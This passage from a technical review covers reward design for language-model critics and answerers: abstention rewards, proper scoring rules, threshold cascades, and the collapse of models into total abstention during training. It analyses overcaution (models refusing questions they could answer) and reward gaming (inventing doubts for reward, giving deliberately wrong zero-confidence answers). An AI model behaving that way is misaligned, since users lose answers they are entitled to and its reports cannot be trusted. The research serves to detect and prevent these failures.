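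Another method that Pan and colleagues describe lets the user choose a risk level t between 0 and 1, and sets the reward for abstaining at 2t − 1. When λ is 1, the threshold formula then gives t. This method does change when the model should abstain, and it leaves that choice to someone who knows how serious a mistake would be.

### Abstaining until enough information arrives

A model may also be unable to answer because the user has not yet supplied all the facts. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations in which a user reveals a problem piece by piece. Models often answer too early and then build on their mistakes. The paper's method, RLAAR, trains a model in simulated conversations about mathematics and programming. In most conversations, the model eventually receives every piece, and a correct final answer earns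 1. In 10%, the researchers withhold some pieces, and only an abstention earns 1. Everything else earns 0.

RLAAR rewards abstaining as much as a right answer, but only when the problem is missing information. A model that abstains because it finds a complete problem too hard gets no reward. Unlike RLAAR, TruthRL also rewards a model for recognising the limits of its own knowledge.

After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained in 73.4% of incomplete conversations, up from 33.5%. It also solved more of the complete problems. Its accuracy on problems given in pieces rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its accuracy when it received all the pieces at once. On database tasks, which were not in the training data, its accuracy on problems given in pieces rose from 46.1% to 63.2%.

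Li and colleagues then varied the share of incomplete conversations when training a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. A model that cannot tell complete problems from incomplete ones would earn more reward by always abstaining if its success rate were below the figure in the last column.

| Incomplete conversations in training | Accuracy retained when a problem comes in pieces | Abstention on incomplete problems | Break-even success rate |
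|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% | – |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% | 11% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% | 25% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% | 43% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% | 67% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% | 100% |

Training that rewarded only right answers made the model abstain less than before, as Kalai and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect. Adding 10% incomplete conversations improved both measures, probably because the model made fewer early guesses that could mislead it later. With larger shares, it increasingly abstained on problems it should have solved. Li and colleagues' explanation is that abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems.

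Another possible reason, based on the break-even rates, is that the model could earn as much by always abstaining as by always answering. If m is the share of incomplete conversations and c is the model's success rate on complete ones, always abstaining earns m on average and always answering earns (1 − m)c. When half the conversations are incomplete, always abstaining earns at least as much as always answering, however good the model is. A model that could reliably spot missing information would earn more than either strategy by abstaining only when information was missing, so the falling accuracy suggests that this model could not reliably spot it.

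RLAAR combines the abstention reward with a gradual schedule, which starts with complete problems and splits them into more pieces as the model improves. When Li and colleagues skipped this schedule, Qwen3-1.7B retained only 63.2% of its accuracy and abstained on 57.8% of incomplete problems.

### What abstention would mean for a critic

TruthRL, TIAR and RLAAR all trained models that answer questions or solve problems, not critics. Those models give or withhold a single answer, but a critic may produce both an overall verdict and any number of findings. It could therefore abstain on the verdict or on individual findings.

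One way to abstain is to withhold the whole verdict, which makes sense when a proof critic cannot follow a step that the rest of the proof depends on. The designer may also want different penalties for different mistakes, because approving flawed work can do more harm than rejecting sound work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, abstaining earns 0, approving flawed work loses 9 and rejecting sound work loses 3. By Chow's rule, the critic should approve if the chance of a flaw is below 10%, reject if it is above 75%, and abstain in between. If both mistakes lose 1 instead, the range for abstaining disappears, because the likelier verdict is right at least half the time and so earns at least 0 on average.

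In code review, however, a critic that withholds its whole verdict because it cannot open the time-zone file could leave a real bug elsewhere in the change unreported. It can instead mark only the time-zone finding as unverified and explain that it could not check the server's setting.

The reward for such a finding could build on the earlier example, in which a confident report earned 9 if the flaw was real and −4 if it was not. An unverified finding might earn 7 if the flaw is real, because the reader has to do more of the checking, and −2 if it is not, because the reader knew it was uncertain. For the time-zone bug, which has a 40% chance of being real, the expected rewards are:

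| Response | Flaw is real | Flaw is not real | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report it as a fact | 9 | −4 | 1.2 |
| Mark it as unverified | 7 | −2 | 1.6 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the critic should report nothing if the chance of a real flaw is below 22%, mark the finding as unverified between 22% and 50%, and report it as a fact above 50%. Without the middle option, it would report nothing below 31%. It would still have an incentive to check when it can. If it opened the file, it would earn 9 in the 40% of cases where the bug was real and report nothing in the rest, for an average of 3.6.

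The reward for an unverified finding has to depend on whether the flaw turns out to be real. A model that answers questions can abstain only once per question, which limits how much it can gain from a fixed reward for abstaining. But a critic that got a fixed reward for each unverified finding could keep inventing doubts about sound work.

Developers would also need training cases where they know the critic cannot verify the finding. They could borrow RLAAR's approach and hide the time-zone file in some reviews. The critic would earn a reward for marking the finding as unverified when the file is missing, and for confirming or dropping it when the file is there. If too many reviews had missing files, though, the critic might learn to mark everything as unverified without checking.

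## Rewarding calibrated confidence and setting the abstention threshold afterwards

A developer can avoid that problem by not rewarding abstention. The critic always gives a verdict and states how confident it is, and whoever uses the critic decides how much confidence is enough.

The main argument for this approach is that the best threshold depends on how people use the critic, and its trainer may not know how they will use it. In the earlier examples, the break-even confidence ranged from about 6% for a serious bug found during training to 80% for a minor one reported to a programmer. Rewarding abstention builds one threshold into the critic, so a developer might have to train a separate critic for each use. A critic that reports its confidence can serve all of them, and the online shop can change its threshold when it starts selling abroad.

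This works only if the stated confidence is honest, so the reward has to make honesty pay.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that the true belief earns the most on average. The best-known example is the Brier score,

(q − o)²,

where q is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the verdict turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose a verdict has a 70% chance of being right. The last column shows what would happen if the penalty were the plain distance between q and o, without squaring.

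| Stated confidence | Brier penalty if right | Brier penalty if wrong | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Under the Brier score, the honest report of 0.7 has the lowest expected penalty. If p is the true probability and q is the reported probability, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the case is. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, here 0.04 for a report of 0.5 and 0.09 for a report of 1.0.

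A reward that subtracts the absolute difference between the critic's score and the correct score favors claiming certainty. DeepSeekMath-V2's score reward, 1 − |s′ − s|, has this form. If a proof has a 70% chance of deserving a 1 and a 30% chance of deserving a 0, the critic maximizes its expected reward by giving it 1 rather than hedging with 0.5.

The log score, another proper rule, penalises a model by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong verdict with 99.9% confidence has a Brier penalty of just under 1 but a log penalty of 6.9, and at 100% confidence the log penalty is infinite.

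### Combining correctness with confidence

A model that answers questions could exploit the Brier score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of 0, which incurs no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer:

R = o − (q − o)².

A right answer then earns 2q − q² and a wrong one loses q². If the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing, so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer with honest confidence. The log score would not work here, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than a deliberately wrong one.

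Damani and colleagues' reward trains a model for all abstention thresholds at once, whereas a fixed reward for abstaining trains it for one. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if q is above a threshold t, gaining 1 − t if the answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. These stakes have the same ratio as Kalai and colleagues' penalties. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a right answer gains the user q − q²/2 on average and a wrong one loses q²/2. Both figures are exactly half of the corresponding amounts in Damani and colleagues' reward.

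Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error | Other sets, AUROC |
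|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured over ten groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model trained only for correctness did about as badly on HotpotQA as if it had always claimed certainty. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated its calibration error there and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

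A user who sets a threshold needs a good AUROC as well as a low calibration error. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would be well calibrated on HotpotQA, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.69 is modest. The average probability that the correctness-only model assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, although it was far too high as a measure of confidence. So on HotpotQA the Brier term mostly corrected the scale of the confidence scores. It helped more with ranking on the other datasets.

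On mathematics, the Brier term lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. A separate confidence model also reached 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

These results come from models that answer questions. A critic's task is simpler in one respect, because "correct" with 30% confidence means the same as "incorrect" with 70%. The critic can therefore report only the probability that the work is correct, which also prevents it from exploiting the reward by giving deliberately wrong answers.

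### The Explanatory Verifier

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained a critic of this kind, the Explanatory Verifier. It reads a problem and two candidate answers, writes out its reasoning and rates each answer from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). The reward first converts a rating v into a probability,

p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v,

then gives ln p̂ if the answer is right and ln(1 − p̂) if it is wrong. This is the log score, also called cross-entropy. The critic's total reward is the sum for the two answers. A rating of 10 earns −0.11 for a right answer and −2.30 for a wrong one, while a rating of 5 earns −0.69 either way.

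The conversion keeps the penalty finite but distorts the ratings. A critic's expected reward is highest when p̂, not v/10, equals the true probability. At 70% confidence in an answer, the best rating is therefore 7.5, and at either 90% or 99% it is 10. A user could convert the ratings back to probabilities, but could not set a useful threshold above 90%.

Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, first on pairs of answers to mathematics problems and then on a mixture of mathematics and programming. In the second stage, the ratings bunched around 5. That is the appropriate rating when a critic cannot judge between the answers, and the bunching resembles the overuse of abstention. The researchers thought the critic was running out of space to reason, so they doubled the length limit, encouraged more varied outputs and removed the hardest problems. Removing those problems also gave the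 critic less practice on cases where doubt might have been justified.

In use, a generator produces two answers and the critic rates them. If the critic judges both wrong, the generator tries again, up to a limit. With a low limit, this method was more accurate than a majority vote among the same number of answers. With a high limit, it was about as accurate as voting but used fewer tokens. The critic also got better at recognising when both answers were wrong. Voting fails when several attempts share the same mistake, because agreement between answers counts as evidence that they are right.

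Using the critic's written reasoning as feedback produced mixed results. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, a gain of about two of the 30 problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 77% to 76%. As evidence of better calibration, Garg and colleagues show that the ratings of right and wrong answers moved further apart and varied less. This makes a threshold easier to set, but it doesn't show that answers rated 7 are right about 70% of the time.

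### Other uses of scoring rules

Rewards based on confidence can also give GRPO more to learn from. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) scores two replies for helpfulness and ranks them. It earns 4 points for the right ranking and loses points according to how far its scores are from the labelled ones. In 78% of groups, every sampled judgement favoured the same reply, so a reward for the ranking alone would have given no training signal from those groups. The distance penalty still distinguished better judgements from worse ones. However, the judge learned to match helpfulness scores, not to estimate how likely it was to be right.

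The choice of scoring rule may matter less than using one at all. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used several rules to train models to predict events, then tested them on 965 new questions. Every trained version had a better Brier score and a lower calibration error than the original model. Training with the Brier score produced the best Brier score and AUROC, while training with the log score produced the best log score and the lowest calibration error. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to ordinary fine-tuning and proves that the resulting penalty is lowest when a model puts all its probability on the confidence figure closest to its true chance of being right.

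Findings are harder to reward this way than verdicts. Suppose a critic received Damani and colleagues' reward for each finding. A finding with probability p of being real, reported with confidence p, would earn p² on average. Since p² is never negative, the critic would gain by listing every faint suspicion or by splitting one flaw into several. With the Brier penalty alone, the same finding would earn −p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever the critic is uncertain, so it would report only flaws it was certain of.

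A developer can avoid this by fixing the list of items in advance. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes a judge that reads a solution split into numbered steps and gives the probability that each step contains the first error, as well as the probability that no step contains an error. The judge located first errors better than a specialised critic, with an average F1 score of 0.77 compared with 0.72, but it is also larger, with 26 billion parameters compared with 7 billion.

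### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

A critic's confidence can also be useful without any special training. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) studied judges that predict which of two answers people would prefer. Asking GPT-4 for its confidence worked badly, with a calibration error of 0.215 on AlpacaEval, a set of chat answers. The researchers instead simulated a panel of annotators by prompting the judge five times, each time with five example choices by a different person, and averaging the resulting probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average is close to 50% and the judge's confidence is low.

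This cut the calibration error to 0.095. When Jung and colleagues gave the example choices random labels, the error still fell to 0.113, so most of the improvement did not depend on simulating real people. Much of it seems to come from averaging over different prompts.

Next, they used about 500 cases with known human preferences to choose a threshold. The search starts with a very high threshold and lowers it gradually. Suppose the target is 90% agreement with people, the allowed chance of missing it is 10%, and 100 of the cases are above the current threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 5 of them, the threshold passes, because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would have 5 or fewer disagreements only about 6% of the time. With 6 disagreements, the chance rises to about 12%, which is over the allowed 10%, so the search stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

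Tests on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chat answers, show why this caution is necessary. The researchers aimed for 85% agreement in each of 1,000 random splits of the data. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of the splits. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled cases, with no margin for chance, succeeded in 54.4%, and the full method in 91.0%.

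The full method also saves money by using several judges, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judges each case first. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the system abstains. The costs below count only calls to OpenAI's models and are relative to having GPT-4 judge every case once.

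| Judges | Target agreement | Actual agreement | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every case | – | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Cascade without GPT-4 | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |
| Cascade with one simulated annotator | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Cascade with one simulated annotator | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| Cascade with five simulated annotators | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 2.85 |

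Using five simulated annotators instead of one more than quadrupled the cost but raised coverage by only 2.3 percentage points. A stricter target had a large effect on coverage.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases come from the same population as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this by setting the thresholds on answers from some models and testing them on answers from others. The thresholds still met their targets more than 90% of the time, though coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. The guarantee covers only average agreement with people, so a judge could meet it while being wrong about most cases of a rare kind, and a judge that agrees with people may still be wrong.

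### Sending disagreements to a real test

Some critics judge work that can be tested reliably, but only with a lot of computation. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine learning program would improve its results, make them worse or leave them the same. Finding out for certain requires training and testing the changed program. In the reinforcement learning stage, a critic received a reward of 1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one, with no reward for confidence or abstention.

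The researchers measured the critic's confidence by sampling 16 critiques of each idea. They accepted the majority's verdict if at most three critiques disagreed with it, and otherwise ran the real test. On a benchmark of past ideas, this rule sent about 30% of ideas to the test and caught about 70% of the critic's errors. The larger of the two critics was right about 63% of the time, so it would be wrong on about 37 of 100 ideas. The rule would catch about 26 of those errors and leave about 11 among the 70 accepted verdicts, an error rate of about 16%.

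The rule misses the other 30% of errors because at least 13 of the 16 critiques give the same wrong verdict. Taking more samples is unlikely to solve this because they all come from the same model and can repeat the same mistake. The benefit of extra samples also largely levelled off beyond 16.

Bai and colleagues then used the critics to train generators of new ideas. The generators produced unfamiliar ideas, and the share that needed a real test rose to 36.3%. A budget of 10,000 tests lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40. The smaller generator's average benchmark score reached 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every idea was tested. These figures leave out the cost of running the critic. If E is the cost of a test, the scheme saves money only when 16 critiques cost less than 0.637E. That is plausible if a test involves training a model, but not if it takes a second to run.

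### Comparison with models trained to abstain

It is often hard to tell from published results whether training a model to abstain works better than setting a threshold afterwards, because the models abstain at different rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare methods at equal coverage in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (2026). If a model trained to abstain answers 73% of questions, they set the other model's threshold so that it also answers 73%, then compare the error rates.

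At equal coverage, a method can make fewer errors only by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong but abstains on 20, 16 of which it would have got wrong. It then makes 24 errors in 80 answers, or 30%. If training also corrects five of those errors, it makes 19, or 24%.

Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. On average, the original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. A threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers disagree in meaning, did equally well, at 84.6%. A threshold on the probability of the answer's words reached only 59.5%, so the choice of confidence measure matters a lot.

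The researchers therefore trained models only to answer correctly and set the abstention threshold afterwards. Their strongest version measured confidence with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations and is trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The table gives average error rates for three models on three sets of factual questions. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training.

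| Method trained to abstain | Its error rate | Error rate of accuracy training and a probe at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, with a reward of 0 for abstaining | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 22.6% |

The threshold method and TruthRL nearly tied. The threshold method won 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, but its average lead came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, its error rate was on average 0.3 percentage points higher than TruthRL's.

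Its clearer advantage is that users can choose any coverage by moving the threshold. In contrast, changing TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, though coverage changed more in Wei and colleagues' own test with retrieved documents. Even when changing the reward does move coverage, it requires retraining, which is slower than moving a threshold. Adding a threshold to a model that already abstains can only lower coverage, because the threshold cannot recover answers the model never gave.

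Setting the threshold afterwards still requires some training, because the probe has to learn from answers known to be right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues also had to refit the probe after training the models for accuracy, which often weakened the models' own signs of confidence. Their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered questions from memory; they did not test critics. Bai and colleagues used a similar method for a critic but did not compare it with a critic trained to abstain.

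### When confidence fails on new work

An abstention threshold depends on accurate confidence estimates, which can be unreliable on unfamiliar work. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted their judge's probabilities by scaling and shifting them, fitting both adjustments on 1,024 mathematics answers, and then used the judge to reward a small generator. On problems that the generator mostly failed, the judge gave the generator's answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were.

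The judge had more serious trouble with code. Before the adjustment, its verdicts with a probability above 90% were right 87% to 94% of the time on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but only 74% of the time on code. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge cannot spot every failure by reading code without running it. Suppose a user accepts verdicts above 90% because a wrong one does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. At 74% accuracy, each verdict has an expected value of 0.74 − 9 × 0.26 = −1.6, so the user would be better off ignoring these verdicts on code.

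New labels can partly repair this. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled code answers lowered the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Refitting takes much less effort than retraining a critic that has learned when to abstain, but someone has to notice that the work has changed and provide the labels.

It is also unclear how much calibration helps when the critic is used only to train a generator. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their judge with a less well calibrated one built on the same model. The generator scored 76.8% on a mathematics benchmark when trained with their judge and 75.5% when trained with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. They ran each version once, and the better-calibrated judge is their own company's. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so it depends more on whether the judge ranks those answers correctly than on whether answers it rates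 70% likely to be correct are right 70% of the time.

### The cost of escalation

Setting a threshold also leaves some cases undecided. Jung and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a million comparisons. At their 85% target, the cascade with five simulated annotators would leave about 368,000 of them undecided. If a person needed two minutes for each and earned the $15 an hour that the researchers paid their annotators, settling these cases would take about 12,000 hours and cost $184,000. The savings on calls to GPT-4 could be far smaller.

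The threshold should therefore depend on what happens next. Suppose a wrong verdict costs L, a second opinion costs E, and that opinion is wrong with probability e. Accepting a verdict with confidence p has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while escalating costs E + eL. Escalation is cheaper when

p < 1 − e − E/L.

If a wrong verdict costs 10 and a check that is always right costs 1, the user should escalate verdicts below 90% confidence. If the checker is wrong 20% of the time, the threshold falls to 70%. If the cost of the check also rises from 1 to 4, the threshold falls to 40%. Escalation would then never be worthwhile for a critic choosing between two verdicts, because it is always at least 50% sure of the likelier one.

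The checker may also do worst on the cases it receives. In another test by Jung and colleagues, people agreed with the majority view 90.2% of the time on cases that the cascade judged, but only 81.5% of the time on cases where it abstained. This suggests that the judges' low confidence was justified, and that asking one more person would often not settle those cases.

A confidence figure also doesn't show what would resolve the critic's doubt. A critic might be 40% sure of the time-zone bug because it cannot open the settings file, or because it cannot follow the program's logic. Someone with access to the file could settle the first case, while the second needs a stronger critic or a test. In both cases, a scoring rule rewards the critic for its 40% estimate but not for explaining why it is unsure.

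## Whether a reward for abstaining teaches a critic to recognise doubt or to stay silent

In theory, a critic that knows how likely it is to be right will withhold the same verdicts whether a developer rewards abstention or rewards honest confidence and sets a threshold afterwards. The dispute is over what training does to a critic that doesn't know this. Supporters of abstention rewards can point out that TruthRL abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. But a model can also avoid every penalty without knowing its own limits, by abstaining on everything, and a critic that learned to do this would be of little use.

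### How training can lead to total abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how a model can end up this way. They study a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. They set λ to 4.5 in their experiments with language models, so the model should answer only when it is more than 82% sure.

If training could adjust a model's probability of answering each question separately, it would do so according to the expected reward for that question alone. Che and colleagues prove that, with a weak KL anchor, such a model learns to answer above the threshold and abstain below it, as the designer intended.

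A model uses the same parameters for every question, so a change that makes it answer one question less often tends to affect the others too. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on a fifth of the questions and a 25% chance on the rest. With a λ of 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.73 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.13, so answering everything loses an average of 2.36 per question. The quickest way to reduce that loss is to answer all questions less often, including the easy ones.

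The model could still learn to tell the two groups apart and go back to answering the easy ones, but the feedback it needs for this dries up. Let P be the probability that it answers a question, and m the expected reward for answering. The gradient is the signal that tells training which way to adjust the model and how strongly. For the internal score that the model converts into P, the reward gradient is

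P(1 − P) × m.

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.0099 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. If the model almost never answers, training has few chances to reward it for answering.

The KL anchor should prevent this by pulling the model back towards its starting version, but its pull contains the same factor, P(1 − P). If the model originally answered 88% of the time, the pull is more than 400 times weaker when P is 0.01% than when it is 50%. The penalty averages over what the model writes now, so answers the model has stopped giving hardly affect it. Averaging over what the starting version would have written would keep the model answering some of the time, but the usual training methods don't do this.

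Meanwhile, the average training reward rises from −2.36 towards 0. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so a developer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement while coverage disappears. The model can eventually recover, but it has to learn to tell the questions apart from very little feedback, which may take longer than the training run lasts.

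### How GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO can add another problem, because the standard version divides each response's credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model samples eight responses and seven abstain. The table shows the credit for the one response that answers.

| The one answer | Reward | Group average | Spread | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2.65 |
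| Wrong, with λ = 1 | −1 | −0.13 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, with λ = 9 | −9 | −1.13 | 2.98 | −2.65 |

Once answers are rare, GRPO takes away as much credit for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, whatever penalty the designer chose. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. If the designer set the penalty λ to 4.5, GRPO then encourages the model to answer questions on which it is 50% to 82% sure, although the designer wanted it to abstain.

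This happens only while most groups contain at most one answer. When several responses in a group answer, the designer's penalty discourages answering. If the model could adjust its abstention rate separately for each question, the two effects would balance on these questions when it answered roughly once per group. Group size, not the penalty, would then determine how often it abstained.

Che and colleagues tested this by training only a small decision layer on top of a frozen language model. When answers were rare, changing the penalty did not affect the direction or strength of training. The answer rate at which the penalty began to have an effect was 3.8 times lower with groups of 256 responses than with groups of 64, close to the predicted factor of 4.

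Developers can avoid the shift by leaving out the division, but this doesn't prevent the collapse. Throwing away groups in which every response abstains and sampling new ones doesn't prevent it either. Each update becomes more effective but requires more samples, and the two effects cancel.

### The collapse in language models

For the main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They chose the questions so that answering all of them would lose points. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on four fifths of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. Each response had to begin with one of two words, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of each. They did not divide credits by the spread, as GRPO does, so the change this makes to the penalty could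 not have caused the result.

The researchers then tested the model on 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three training runs, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten updates, and by the end it was no more than 0.002%. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

In a second set of runs, the researchers isolated the cause by removing the reward signal from the hard questions but leaving the KL anchor and everything else unchanged. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 100% throughout, so the reward signal from the hard questions had trained the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the original runs, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor's gradient was almost zero. In the comparison runs, the reward gradient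 at the same point was 108.

The 7-billion-parameter version behaved differently in two ways, though the researchers ran it only once. It was already cautious before training, when its probability of answering the easy questions was about 55%. That probability fell close to zero within ten updates and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000. Then the model recovered, and by update 8,000 the median was back at 100%. The average was only 65%, so the model was still withholding answers to many questions it could have answered.

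Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training, rewarding it for both correctness and honest confidence, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use. They tested this on the same mixture, with a small added layer to read the model's confidence. Coverage on the easy questions at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80% in the three runs of the smaller model, and reached 98% in the single run of the larger one. Accuracy also improved, perhaps because a model that keeps answering continues to get feedback. Neither model stated its confidence in words, so the test doesn't show whether training written confidence would work as well.

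They also recommend weighting correctness more heavily than the Brier score. With equal weights, as in Damani and colleagues' reward, an honest answer earns p² on average, so a model that is almost always wrong gains very little from a small improvement. With a weight of 2 on correctness, the average becomes p + p², apart from a constant, and the same improvement earns much more.

Rewarding confidence alone does not prevent abstention. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Qwen3-4B abstained on about 3% of mathematics problems before training and on about 99% after training with either the log score or the Brier score. This is probably because, as described earlier, a scoring rule alone does not penalise a useless response given with zero confidence.

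### When the collapse should not happen

The proof depends on three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer from a limited internal signal that all questions share.
- Abstaining is something the model chooses to do in training, not the result of a threshold that someone applies later.

If any of these fails, the collapse disappears in the models that Che and colleagues analysed. Those models are very simple, with a decision layer of only four parameters. Che and colleagues extended part of the proof to models that write full responses, but only if answers and refusals come from separate parameters, which they don't in ordinary language models. The experiments suggest that ordinary models collapse anyway, but they cover only one family of models and don't include a model that can express doubt in its own words at any point in a response.

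One objection is that models trained with a ternary reward, both by Wei and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, did not learn to abstain every time. Che and colleagues reply that both teams set λ to 1, so GRPO had no larger penalty to erase, and that answering everything probably did not lose points on either team's training data.

The TruthRL results partly support this reply. With retrieved documents, Llama gained slightly from answering even before training. Without documents, Qwen lost about 0.39 points per question before training, and afterwards it abstained on most questions (about 69%) but did not collapse completely. These figures come from test questions, so they are only a rough guide to whether answering lost points in training.

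How often a model loses points by answering every question depends on the questions. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts one point for each wrong answer. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

A model can also avoid learning to stay silent if it improves quickly enough. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, which it initially got right 70% of the time. In two runs with a penalty of about 9 for a wrong answer, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. In one run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, even though answering everything initially lost it about 0.2 points per problem.

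They suggest that the outcome of training depends on whether the model gets better at the task before it stops attempting it. They tested this on a logic task that offered a guaranteed reward for an unproved claim and a larger reward for a harder claim with a full derivation. In some runs, a checker rewarded only valid derivations. In others, the reward for attempting one was random but had the same average at the start, so improving earned nothing extra. They compared nine pairs of runs in which attempting a derivation initially earned less than the unproved claim. With the checker, five runs ended with the model mostly attempting derivations, two were undecided and two collapsed. With random rewards, all nine collapsed.

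The size of the penalty seems to matter in other work too. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with different penalties, and each model did best when tested with a penalty close to its training penalty. This suggests that abstention training can teach different attitudes to risk. But Bottman and Oblomkov point out that one penalty in the same study made a model abstain too much only temporarily, while a harsher one made it abstain on everything.

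### What models learn about their own doubt

Even a model that avoids collapse may learn nothing new about what it knows. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs on two models that answer factual questions. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

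For comparison, the untrained models followed a simple rule. They sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where the answers disagreed most, exactly as often as the trained model abstained. On a scale where abstaining on everything scores 50 and answering everything correctly scores 100, models trained with an answer key scored 0.8 points lower on average than untrained models using the rule. Models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points higher, which could be due to chance.

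Training therefore taught the models to do in one response what would otherwise take 32. This is useful, but the uncertainty was already present in the untrained models. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a threshold on an untrained model's uncertainty identified likely errors as well as TruthRL did.

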